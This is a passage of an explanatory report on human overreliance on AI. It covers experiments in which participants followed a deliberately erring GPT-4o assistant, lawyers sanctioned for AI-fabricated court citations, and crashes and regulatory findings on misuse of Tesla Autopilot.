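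Holstein and colleagues then had 180 people identify objects in distorted photographs with an AI's help. One group earned £0.06 for each right answer. A second earned £0.03, plus £0.03 if they had chosen to solve the problem themselves. A third earned £0.03, plus £0.06 if they had solved it themselves and the AI's confidence was low. The third group's targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved performance, while the second group's fixed bonus led people to chase it even when that made them less accurate. Everyone could see the AI's confidence, so the targeted bonus probably worked mainly by making effort worthwhile. But it may also have drawn attention to the cases where the AI's confidence was low.

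### The cognitive surrender experiments

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, changed both things at once. In three main experiments, run at the Wharton business school and online, they studied "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

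Participants with AI could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o about each puzzle. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short justification each time.

In the first experiment, 238 people could use the assistant and 121 could not. Those who had it used it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they asked it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong, including puzzles on which they never asked it. They were also more confident (77 out of 100, compared with 65), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

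The 79.8% figure overstates how often the assistant misled people. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to think of themselves, so some participants would have given them anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that counting how often people accept an AI's answer can't separate reliance from agreement. Some researchers therefore ask for a person's own answer first and count how often they switch. Shaw and Nave didn't do this, but their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. The assistant's wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points overall, and participants asked for its help on about 53% of those puzzles. That works out to about 27 fewer correct answers for every 100 requests that got a wrong answer.

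The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. These participants followed the assistant's wrong answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those without a limit, and asked it slightly less often. If people followed the assistant mainly to save effort, one might expect the rushed group to follow it more. However, the limit also made the assistant harder to use, because typing a question and reading the reply took up some of the 30 seconds.

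In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each question they answered correctly, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

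### Lack of effort or mistaken belief

Shaw and Nave found that pay and feedback together reduced the share of wrong answers that people followed from 80.0% to 57.7%. The pay gave people a reason to try harder, but greater effort may not explain all of the fall, because the feedback also showed them that the assistant made mistakes. The two were always given together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

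Each participant also answered one puzzle without the assistant. Pay and feedback raised accuracy on that puzzle from 42.4% to 64.2%, but only from 30.7% to 45.5% on puzzles where the assistant was wrong. Much of the effect therefore probably came from people thinking harder about the puzzles, with or without the assistant.

Marcoccia and colleagues tested pay without feedback by asking people questions about visual details in films. In two experiments, participants were reminded before every question that they would win or lose ten cents. People without AI got about 27% right with or without the money. Among people with AI, which gave wrong advice nearly every time, the money raised accuracy from 11% to 16% in one experiment and from 7% to 14% in the other. That closed about a third of the gap between people with and without AI. In an earlier experiment, where the researchers mentioned the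 payment only once, it closed only about a tenth of the gap.

Some evidence also suggests who is more likely to follow wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the assistant once they had asked it, but enjoying effortful thinking made no reliable difference. In all three experiments combined, people who enjoyed such thinking did resist wrong answers more, but trust was still the stronger predictor. In the third puzzle experiment, people were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right, which also suggests that they misunderstood the risk, as confidence did in the film experiments.

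As a rough judgement, lack of effort explains perhaps a quarter to a third of the overreliance in these experiments, and mistaken belief explains most of the rest. The split is uncertain because some people who followed a wrong answer may have been unable to solve the puzzle. The payments were also tiny, and someone who wouldn't think hard for 20 cents might do so for $20. Outside the laboratory, lack of effort could matter more, because checking a long report takes far more work than solving a puzzle.

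### What logs of behaviour show

Employers can rarely run experiments like these on their staff, but they often have records of what people did on their computers. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting of 77 people working with a chatbot. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's answers, such as false admission prices, and measured how much these errors affected each participant's work.

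They split the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and had software group similar stretches together. Five patterns distinguished people who overrelied more from those who overrelied less:

- When planning the trip, heavy overreliers copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing. Others did so one to three times and sometimes revised the text afterwards.
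- People who overrelied less often read the task carefully before they started.
- In the ranking task, heavy overreliers went back to the chatbot for each item, while others read its answer once and then worked alone.
- Heavy overreliers moved large blocks of text around, while others corrected particular words and sentences.
- Some heavy overreliers paused, questioned the chatbot's answer and then accepted it anyway.

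The last pattern is the most informative about motive, although only nine people showed it. One of them asked the chatbot, "But there is no air on the moon?" Someone who has decided to accept the risk of an error has little reason to ask. These participants seem to have suspected a mistake but trusted the chatbot to judge its own answer, which is closer to misunderstanding the risk.

The other patterns are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the same behaviour can come from not knowing that chatbots hallucinate, low motivation or a shortage of time. Their participants had 15 minutes per task. Someone who pastes six paragraphs without editing them isn't correcting them on the screen, but the log doesn't record why. The log may also not show a check that she made on her phone or in her head.

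How often people reject an AI's advice isn't a good measure of their judgement either, and a manager who looked only at that number might praise the wrong people. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and they overrode it in 30.5% of cases. More than two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Participants rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, which is only slightly better than overriding at random.

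Logs are more useful when they cover work with different stakes. An analyst who checks every figure in reports for the board but none in internal notes probably knows that the tool makes mistakes. If she checks nothing, she could be mistaken, optimistic or short of time. A company could also tell half its staff the tool's true error rate and see whether they start editing more of what they paste. That would show roughly how many people had misunderstood the tool, but not which of the others had knowingly accepted the risk.

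### Errors and violations in a driving simulator

Driving researchers have tried to separate errors from violations using recorded behaviour alone. De Winter, Wieringa and colleagues (2007), in *Violations and errors during simulation-based driver training*, analysed records of 520 learner drivers who each completed 15 simulator lessons at Dutch driving schools. The simulator logged 52 kinds of failure, and the researchers looked for kinds that tended to occur in the same drivers.

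The researchers found two groups of failures. The first was mostly speeding, following too closely and moving the clutch too fast, which they took to be violations. The second was mostly poor steering and using the wrong gear or pedal, which they took to be errors. Men had more failures of the first type and women more of the second, as in earlier questionnaires. However, the two groups together accounted for only 11.9% of the variation in failures. The simulator didn't record what anyone intended, so the researchers relied on those questionnaires to interpret the groups.

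An act by itself can be misleading. Approaching a red light too fast looks like a violation, but the learners who did it in the simulator tended to be those who steered badly, not those who sped. The researchers explain that the traffic lights were hard to see and often disappeared behind the rear-view mirror. An examiner who saw only the log might have lectured these learners on obeying the law, which would not have given them the better view of the road they needed.

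Practice also affected the two types differently. In a lane-keeping exercise where the computer set the speed, the error rate fell by about a quarter each time practice time doubled. In an exercise where learners repeatedly started and stopped at their own pace, they got faster but more often moved the clutch too quickly. This suggests that a failure is probably an error if it becomes rarer with practice, and may be a violation if it becomes more common. This test is less reliable for AI tools, because a user who checks less each month may be knowingly taking more risks, or she may have come to believe after a long run of good answers that the tool doesn't fail.

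### Explanations after an incident

The obvious alternative is to ask people why they did it, but they often can't say, even when they have nothing to hide. Liu and colleagues asked participants about their strategies after each task, and some gave vague answers, describing their feelings towards the chatbot more than their reasons for particular actions. In pilot tests, the researchers also asked people to think aloud while working, but people stopped talking when nobody supervised them, and supervision made the task more demanding.

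Asking about beliefs can also change what people do. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked for a confidence rating after each answer, people who had neither AI nor money at stake declined to answer 17% of the time, compared with 32% to 44% in the experiments without ratings. The researchers suspected that the ratings had encouraged people to guess. What people say about a tool may also differ from what they would bet on it. Anthis and colleagues found that failures on easy diagrams lowered participants' stated expectations of AI more than failures on hard ones did, but the difference in their bids was too small to be reliable.

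After an incident, saying "I didn't know it could do that" also usually attracts less blame than "I knew, but I was busy", so investigators will tend to hear the first explanation more often than it is true. The same problem affects lawyers' explanations for fabricated citations. The incentive can reverse when someone had a duty to understand the tool. A specialist who has trained colleagues to use it may prefer to say she forgot a check, because ignorance would be more embarrassing.

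People are more candid when nobody is deciding whether to punish them. In a focus group for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, one novice developer described feeling ashamed of having to rely on AI instead of their own knowledge. The student knew they were relying on AI, but may not have known how often it was wrong. The same shame could lead people to understate their reliance when a manager asks about it.

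Evidence from before the incident is usually better than a later explanation. Earlier messages may show that an employee joked about the chatbot's invented references, or that she asked a colleague whether it looked things up. If she had caught a false reference the month before, she can hardly say that she didn't know it could happen. Having attended a training session is weaker evidence, because she may not have listened. Hiding her use of AI shows that she expected disapproval, but she could have known that the company banned the tool without knowing that it made mistakes.

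Once investigators know which reference is false, it looks obviously suspicious to them, and they may conclude that the document's author must have noticed it and taken a chance. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. One precaution is to mix the document with others that contain no errors, give them all to several colleagues who don't know what happened, and ask which references they would have checked. If few pick out the false one, the author probably didn't notice it either, though she may still have known that the tool sometimes invents references.

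## Fabricated citations in court filings

Courts can order a lawyer to explain a false citation, and they usually publish their decisions. Their decisions about AI-fabricated citations now form the largest public record of any single kind of AI misuse.

### The Avianca case

In 2023, a lawyer for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline's motion to dismiss the case. According to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, the reply cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. SDNY Blog reports that the lawyer had not understood that ChatGPT could invent cases. If so, his mistake was much like that of a user who thinks a chatbot looks things up.

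The next three months are harder to put down to misunderstanding. Avianca's lawyers questioned the cases in mid-March, and in April Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. Mata's lawyers filed copies of opinions that ChatGPT had also made up. They began to tell the truth only on 25 May, after Castel had ordered one of them to show why he should not be punished. In June, Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote in *Mata v. Avianca* that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the truth early, and he found bad faith because of their "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements. The case is the best-known example of a lawyer misunderstanding AI, but it also shows how lawyers acted once they had reason to doubt it.

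### Who gets caught

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on how common the problem was. He lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI made up. With a few exceptions, he leaves out allegations.

The database has grown quickly. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports 2,184 by 10 October. The newest count, 2,334, comes from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), published on 23 November.

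Of the 1,492 US entries in October, Vaquill AI counted 885 that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. People who represent themselves may well believe that a chatbot looks up real cases. But even if they knew the risk, they might go ahead. They may not know where to find a court decision or how to read one, which makes checking harder, and they have no law licence to lose.

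Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* is the most detailed study of the lawyers. It covers 114 US cases from June 2023 to early October 2025, taken from a download of Charlotin's database, and excludes the download's 160 cases of people representing themselves. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms with two to 25 lawyers. Five lawyers appeared more than once. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved some version of ChatGPT.

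Pfefferkorn's figure of 90% doesn't show that lawyers at small firms are more careless. She describes the US profession as dominated by small and solo practices, and nobody has compared her figure with the share of court filings that such practices produce. Lawyers at small firms may still be at greater risk, since a solo lawyer has no colleague to check a brief. In the Avianca case, the firm's limited subscription to a legal research service also made its lawyers' research harder.

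### Errors in tools made for lawyers

Legal research companies sell AI tools that search real case law and write an answer from what they find. This reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found these tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Pfefferkorn notes that some companies had claimed their legal tools were "hallucination-free" or avoided the problem. A lawyer who believed this advertising would have underestimated the failure rate through little fault of her own.

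Those rates are for older versions. A later Stanford study found that the newest general models almost never invent references to nonexistent works, according to Gubailovsky's (Губайловский) report in the Russian magazine TechInsider, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. That finding may not hold for court decisions, and a model can also misdescribe a real case.

AI tools sold to lawyers appear fairly often in the court records. Among entries involving US lawyers, Vaquill AI found 117 that named a tool. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. Since most entries name no tool, the true proportions could be quite different.

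One lawyer in Louisiana told the court that she had checked her citations with Westlaw Precision and had not realised that it used AI. In Gharavi v. Google, a lawyer cited a case that did not exist after relying on the research service Bloomberg Law. Charlotin records that the judge refused to impose sanctions because the conduct was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

### What lawyers told the courts

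The Louisiana lawyer's explanation is one of many in 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, which draws mostly on court records. Some lawyers said they hadn't known that AI could invent cases. A California appeals court fined one of them $10,000 for a brief in which nearly all the quotations were fake. He had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and said he didn't know that generative AI often makes up legal sources.

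Others blamed haste. A lawyer in Indiana who had three days to file a brief said he had no time to review his paralegal's draft carefully. Lawyers in Michigan said their internet connection failed shortly before a midnight deadline and they let their usual checks slip. A South Carolina lawyer blamed "haste and a naïve understanding of the technology".

The most common excuse for fabricated citations, according to 404 Media, is that someone else wrote the draft, and it appears in at least seven of the accounts. One lawyer in Washington, DC, had used an AI product from the research company LexisNexis since the previous summer without any trouble, and admitted having "failed to heed the warning provided by Lexis" to check its citations. The lawyer seems to have grown complacent, as people do when a tool rarely fails.

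Lawyers facing punishment have a reason to plead ignorance, so these accounts can't show how common each cause is. Whatever the cause, lawyers have long been responsible for the accuracy of their filings. Carla Wale, a law librarian quoted in Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, says this means reading the cases they cite. Nearly all of these lawyers must have known that. A lawyer who skipped the reading because he thought ChatGPT worked like a search engine broke a rule he knew and also misunderstood the danger, a combination James Reason called a misvention.

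### When someone else used the AI

Delegation is a third route to misuse, alongside misunderstanding the tool and knowingly taking a risk with it. The lawyer who signs the brief may not know that anyone used an AI tool.

Suppose a lawyer believes that her paralegal cites a non-existent case in one brief in 100, which may be roughly right for briefs he writes himself. Then he starts using a chatbot that invents a case in one brief in five. She now underestimates the risk as badly as a user who misunderstands the chatbot, but she sees no sign that anything has changed. A course on chatbot errors would help her only if it made her wonder whether her paralegal uses one.

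The paralegal may also assume that she will check the brief before signing it. If each relies on the other, nobody reads the cases.

Banning AI tools doesn't solve this either. In Alberta, a lawyer who had banned them at his firm filed a brief, written by an outside contractor, that contained invented citations. The province's Court of Appeal held that he "bears ultimate responsibility" for them, Wilbur (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*.

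US judges also hold the signer responsible, but they don't punish everyone equally. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for it. Such leniency may be becoming less common. An ABA Journal article from June 2026, which Currier quotes on an ethics blog, reports that more courts are dealing harshly with lawyers who did not make the AI error themselves.

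### Lawyers who had been warned

Some lawyers clearly knew about the risk. A lawyer's filings after a warning are better evidence of this than repeat offences alone. Pfefferkorn's sample includes five repeat offenders, among them a family-court lawyer whom courts criticised in four cases within 30 days, but he may have filed several of those briefs before anyone caught the first.

In one New York appeal, a lawyer filed 23 fake citations, many of them after learning of the problem. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that he told the judges 90% of his citations were accurate, and that they fined him $5,000 for the hallucinations. In June 2026, Masnick described lawyers for an anti-pornography group who had been caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief with more fake cases. None of these lawyers could still have believed that AI output was always reliable. They may have thought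 they had found all the errors, which would be closer to optimism bias than to informed risk-taking.

Large firms provide another kind of evidence because they often train their lawyers. On 9 April 2026, the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion that contained AI hallucinations. The firm required its lawyers to complete two tracked training modules before using generative AI. In the training, it told them to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to its letter of apology, which Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* quotes. The firm's separate citation-checking process also failed, and the opposing lawyers found the errors.

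If whoever used the AI had taken the training, they probably knew the general risk. The letter says that people didn't follow the firm's policies, but not why. They may have been short of time, since the filing was an emergency motion, and they may also have counted on the citation check to catch any mistakes. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the letter doesn't name the tool, and relays an online commenter's observation that most AI tools now link to their sources. If this one did, checking the citations would have taken little effort.

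A partner at the law firm Butler Snow who helped lead his practice group used ChatGPT in breach of the firm's policy, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. Judge Anna Manasco removed him and two colleagues from the case in July 2025 but found that the firm itself had acted reasonably. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he deleted the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

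These cases show that telling lawyers about the risk is not always enough to stop them. They don't show how many lawyers take the risk knowingly, because large firms account for few of the known cases and attract more attention when they make mistakes.

### How judges treat a claim of ignorance

Early on, lawyers could plausibly say they didn't know AI invented cases. Bloomberg Government reports that judges have become more willing to impose large penalties as knowledge of AI has spread. One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, writing that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

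Ignorance can still matter, because US law distinguishes carelessness from bad faith. In the Avianca case, Castel (2023), in *Order to Show Cause*, listed three possible grounds for punishment:

- Rule 11 of the federal court rules requires a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing. A lawyer can break it through carelessness alone. But when the judge raises the problem and not the opponent, the federal appeals court covering New York and Connecticut generally requires bad faith.
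- A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1927, makes lawyers pay for needlessly dragging out a case. Courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough.
- A court's inherent power to punish misconduct usually requires bad faith or something close to it.

A court can find bad faith even if the lawyer didn't set out to deceive. In the Avianca case, Judge Castel found "conscious avoidance", which means deliberately not finding out something that one suspects. A lawyer who thinks a case looks odd, but doesn't look it up because he would rather not know, is hard to class as either mistaken or informed about the risk. Remorse doesn't necessarily change the finding. In a trademark dispute over a taco restaurant, a Connecticut judge fined a remorseful lawyer $3,500 and still found "subjective bad faith", according to Law360's *Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors*.

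The legal distinction between carelessness and bad faith therefore doesn't match the distinction between misunderstanding a risk and knowingly accepting it. A lawyer who knew the risk and skipped the check because of a deadline may be found only careless if she admits it at once, while one who sincerely believed in the tool may be found to have acted in bad faith because he panicked and lied.

*After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviews 100 recent US cases involving lawyers. Nearly every case with a highly significant error ended in a serious consequence. Serious consequences were also much more common when lawyers misled the court, blamed others or repeated the error, and much less common when they promptly admitted it. Lawyers with smaller errors may find it easier to confess, which could explain part of the difference. But some judges have said that candor affects the penalty. In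 a February 2026 decision quoted by Vaquill AI, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

This gives lawyers a reason to apologise, but not necessarily to be honest about what they knew.

### Have publicity and penalties worked?

The programmer Simon Willison expected news of the Avianca case to "inoculate" many lawyers against similar mistakes. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, took these US figures from Charlotin's database:

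| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 11 | 37 | 524 | 668 |
| Monetary sanctions | not given | not given | 97 | 58 |
| Referrals for discipline | not given | not given | 59 | 21 |

The share of cases that led to a monetary sanction fell from 19% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the share that led to a referral fell from 11% to 3%, although Langham describes the penalties as a continuing crackdown. Some of the 2026 cases were probably still awaiting a decision on punishment, so the real fall may be smaller. Many courts only issue a warning. Of 50 decisions in Charlotin's database from 9 to 23 January 2026, 21 ended with a warning and five with an order to pay money.

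But the largest penalties have grown. Vaquill AI found a penalty of about $110,000 in Oregon, although the median among US lawyers who had to pay was $3,000.

Judge Manasco thought such penalties had failed. In the Butler Snow ruling, quoted by 1819 News, she argued that there would not be so many cases to cite if fines and public embarrassment were effective deterrents. This doesn't follow, because the number of cases also depends on how many people use AI and how often someone notices the errors, both of which have probably risen. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Opposing lawyers now have a financial reason to look for fake citations, since courts have begun to reimburse them for the time they spend on it.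 In Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found the errors. Automatic citation checkers also make the search easier.

Known cases can increase even as a smaller share of AI-assisted briefs contain fake citations. As a hypothetical example, suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs with AI's help in one year, 2% contain a fake citation, and courts catch one in ten of those. That produces 20 known cases. If lawyers file 100,000 such briefs the next year, 0.5% contain a fake, a quarter of the earlier rate, and courts catch three in ten, there are 150 known cases.

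Nobody knows how many court filings contain citations fabricated by AI. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) reports about 955 documented cases among some 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or one in about 42,000. This comparison, from a company that sells software to law firms, makes the problem look very rare, but most of the 40 million cases may have involved no AI, and nobody checked most of the filings for fakes. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal to make courts report all AI-related sanctions. That would give a better count of the people who were caught, but someone would have to check a random sample of filings to estimate how many were not.

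Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves avoids part of the problem. If professional discipline and training were making lawyers more careful, their share of cases should fall, because people who represent themselves are subject to neither. In Langham's figures, lawyers accounted for 40% of US cases in 2025 and 38% in 2026. This is only a rough test, since AI use may have grown faster in one group than the other, but it shows little sign that lawyers have improved more than people who represent themselves.

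### Why cases began to fall in 2026

The number of new cases has started to decline. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November, according to Robert. He mainly credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, users of every kind are making fewer errors without being more careful.

The fall may also be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin adds some decisions long after their date and courts may take months to rule on a bad filing. In the UK, the number of known cases has kept rising. The barrister Matthew Lee's list had 76 confirmed and suspected cases on 3 September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 on 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

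The errors may also be getting harder to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. A reader can detect an invented case by searching for its name, but has to open a real case to check whether it contains a quotation.

### Whom penalties can deter

The usual theory of deterrence multiplies the severity of a penalty by the chance of being caught. Someone who skips a check can be caught only if there is an error to find, so the penalty she expects is

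**chance of a fake citation × chance that someone catches it × penalty**

Suppose a lawyer knows that one in five unchecked briefs contains a fake citation. She thinks courts catch half of those briefs, and she expects the median penalty of $3,000 if she is caught. Her expected penalty for skipping the check is 0.20 × 0.50 × $3,000, or $300. If the check costs $400 and she has nothing else to lose, she skips it. Either certain detection or a $6,000 fine would double the expected penalty to $600, making the check cheaper than skipping it.

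A real lawyer's expected loss may be lower or higher than this calculation suggests. Only 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries that Vaquill AI counted included a sum of money above $1, so a lawyer who is caught may get only a warning. But a fine is only part of the damage. A lawyer in Hawaii whom a court had fined $100 told 404 Media that an opposing lawyer had brought it up in court after a newspaper reported it, and that the publicity was bad for business.

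For a lawyer who believes that fake citations appear in one brief in 10,000, even a $110,000 penalty, with the same chance of detection, adds only $5.50 to what he expects to lose. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention. Such a fine could influence this lawyer only if news of it changed what he believes about the tool. Pfefferkorn also observes that some lawyers who end up in the headlines evidently never read the earlier ones about other lawyers.

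Penalties are more likely to work on lawyers who sign other people's work. These lawyers don't have to know anything about AI to see that they will be penalized for a bad citation, whether a person or an AI wrote it. One Texas lawyer, who still uses a dictation phone, banned AI from his office after his law clerk used it without telling him. He also began requiring his staff to print every case they cite and mark the relevant passage, which would expose an invented case even if someone ignored the ban.

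## Driver-assistance misuse and crashes

Driver assistance has the best measurements of how users adapt to a tool designed to keep them careful. A car can record where the driver was looking and when they last touched the wheel. Researchers have also put cameras in cars and watched for weeks as people got used to the safeguards. In legal cases, by comparison, judges see only the finished brief and have to rely on what lawyers say about how they wrote it.

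### How partial automation works

With partial automation, which engineers call Level 2, the car steers within its lane and controls its speed, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system can't handle a situation. Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise, General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Volvo's Pilot Assist all work this way. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving also needs a driver to supervise it.

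Most of these cars check whether the driver is paying attention. Some measure the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and others use a camera to track the driver's eyes. A driver who seems inattentive gets a reminder, then more insistent alerts. Some cars finally slow down and lock the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

Watching the road while using driver assistance is like checking a chatbot's references, except that the driver has to do it constantly and usually finds nothing wrong. People are bad at this kind of task. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US crashes, distinguishes between drivers whose minds wander unintentionally and drivers who deliberately do something else, such as texting. A wandering mind is a lapse in James Reason's terms, and lapses matter more in driving than in using chatbots.

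### The Autopilot investigation

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed its main investigation of Autopilot on 25 April 2024. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), a summary of the findings, investigators reviewed 956 reported crashes. They set aside 489 because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot wasn't in use or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

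| What happened | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 | 45% |
| The Tesla left the road in slippery conditions | 145 | 31% |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering | 111 | 24% |

Foreseeable misuse of Autopilot, meaning the kind a maker can expect from ordinary drivers, appeared to play a part in at least 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot was easy to switch on and did enough of the driving to encourage drivers to trust it, but its checks on the driver were too weak. This left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

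NHTSA was looking for a defect in the car, so it didn't need to decide what each driver knew. The 211 could include both a driver who thought Autopilot would brake for a parked truck and one who wanted to finish a text message. Another 111 drivers switched off the automatic steering by accident and probably didn't realise that they were now steering alone. Another 145 used Autopilot on slippery roads against Tesla's recommendations, but some may never have read them.

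The figures also don't measure how dangerous Autopilot is, because the summary doesn't compare the crashes with the miles people drove. They can't be used to compare makers fairly either, because makers can report only the crashes they hear about. Ford learned of one fatal crash from a post on a message board and of another from the NTSB a month after it happened.

### The recall

In December 2023, before the investigation closed, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot, acknowledging that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla promised more effective warnings and a clearer indication of whether Autopilot was on. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the cars, or 99%, had received the remedy by January 2026.

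NHTSA doubted that the remedy was adequate and opened a review of the recall the same day it closed the investigation. A second *ODI Resume* (2024) gives its reasons, including 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Tesla had also said that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that in tests with the camera covered, NHTSA could find no difference in the timing of the first warnings before and after the update.

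The 20 crashes are weak evidence that the remedy failed, since some of two million cars would have crashed even with a good one. A more basic problem is that part of the remedy is optional. A driver who wants help staying alert may switch it on, but one who knowingly looks at his phone has good reason to leave it off.

### What owners believe

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of three driver-assistance systems. Its *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The institute's president, David Harkey, took this to mean that early users poorly understood the technology's limits.

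That is probably true of many of them, but a driver can be comfortable because they trust the car or because they accept the risk. Many users also said they had suddenly had to take over because the car did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they weren't supposed to. Those drivers knew the system could fail, though they may still have underestimated how often. Some users said that activities they considered unsafe with the system off were safe with it on, which is better evidence of misunderstanding. Super Cruise users were the most likely to say this.

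IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a later survey in which 1,260 owners watched a video of a driver gently steering from one side of the lane to the other, then said what their own system did when they steered like that. Ford's and Nissan's systems keep helping to steer, while Tesla's and General Motors' stop. Most owners in both groups thought their system kept helping.

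A Tesla driver who nudges the wheel and wrongly thinks that Autopilot is still steering may let go again. This mistake could contribute to crashes like the 111 in which drivers accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering, although nobody has shown that it happened in those crashes.

The survey also suggests that a system's design affects drivers regardless of what they believe about it. When owners imagined passing a truck with a trailer weaving in and out of its lane, those whose systems allowed shared steering were 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. IIHS suggests that drivers are reluctant to intervene if they have to switch the system back on each time.

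### Names and advertising

IIHS thought that names and advertising had contributed to the differences in its 2022 survey. "Autopilot" suggests the systems that fly airliners, while "ProPILOT Assist" suggests help for a driver. But names can't explain everything, because Super Cruise had the highest figure and its name suggests little more than a better cruise control. Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television adverts showed them clapping along to a song.

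The owners also differed in age and gender. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35, and a larger share of ProPILOT Assist owners were women. To measure the effect of a name alone, researchers would have to describe the same system to different people under different names.

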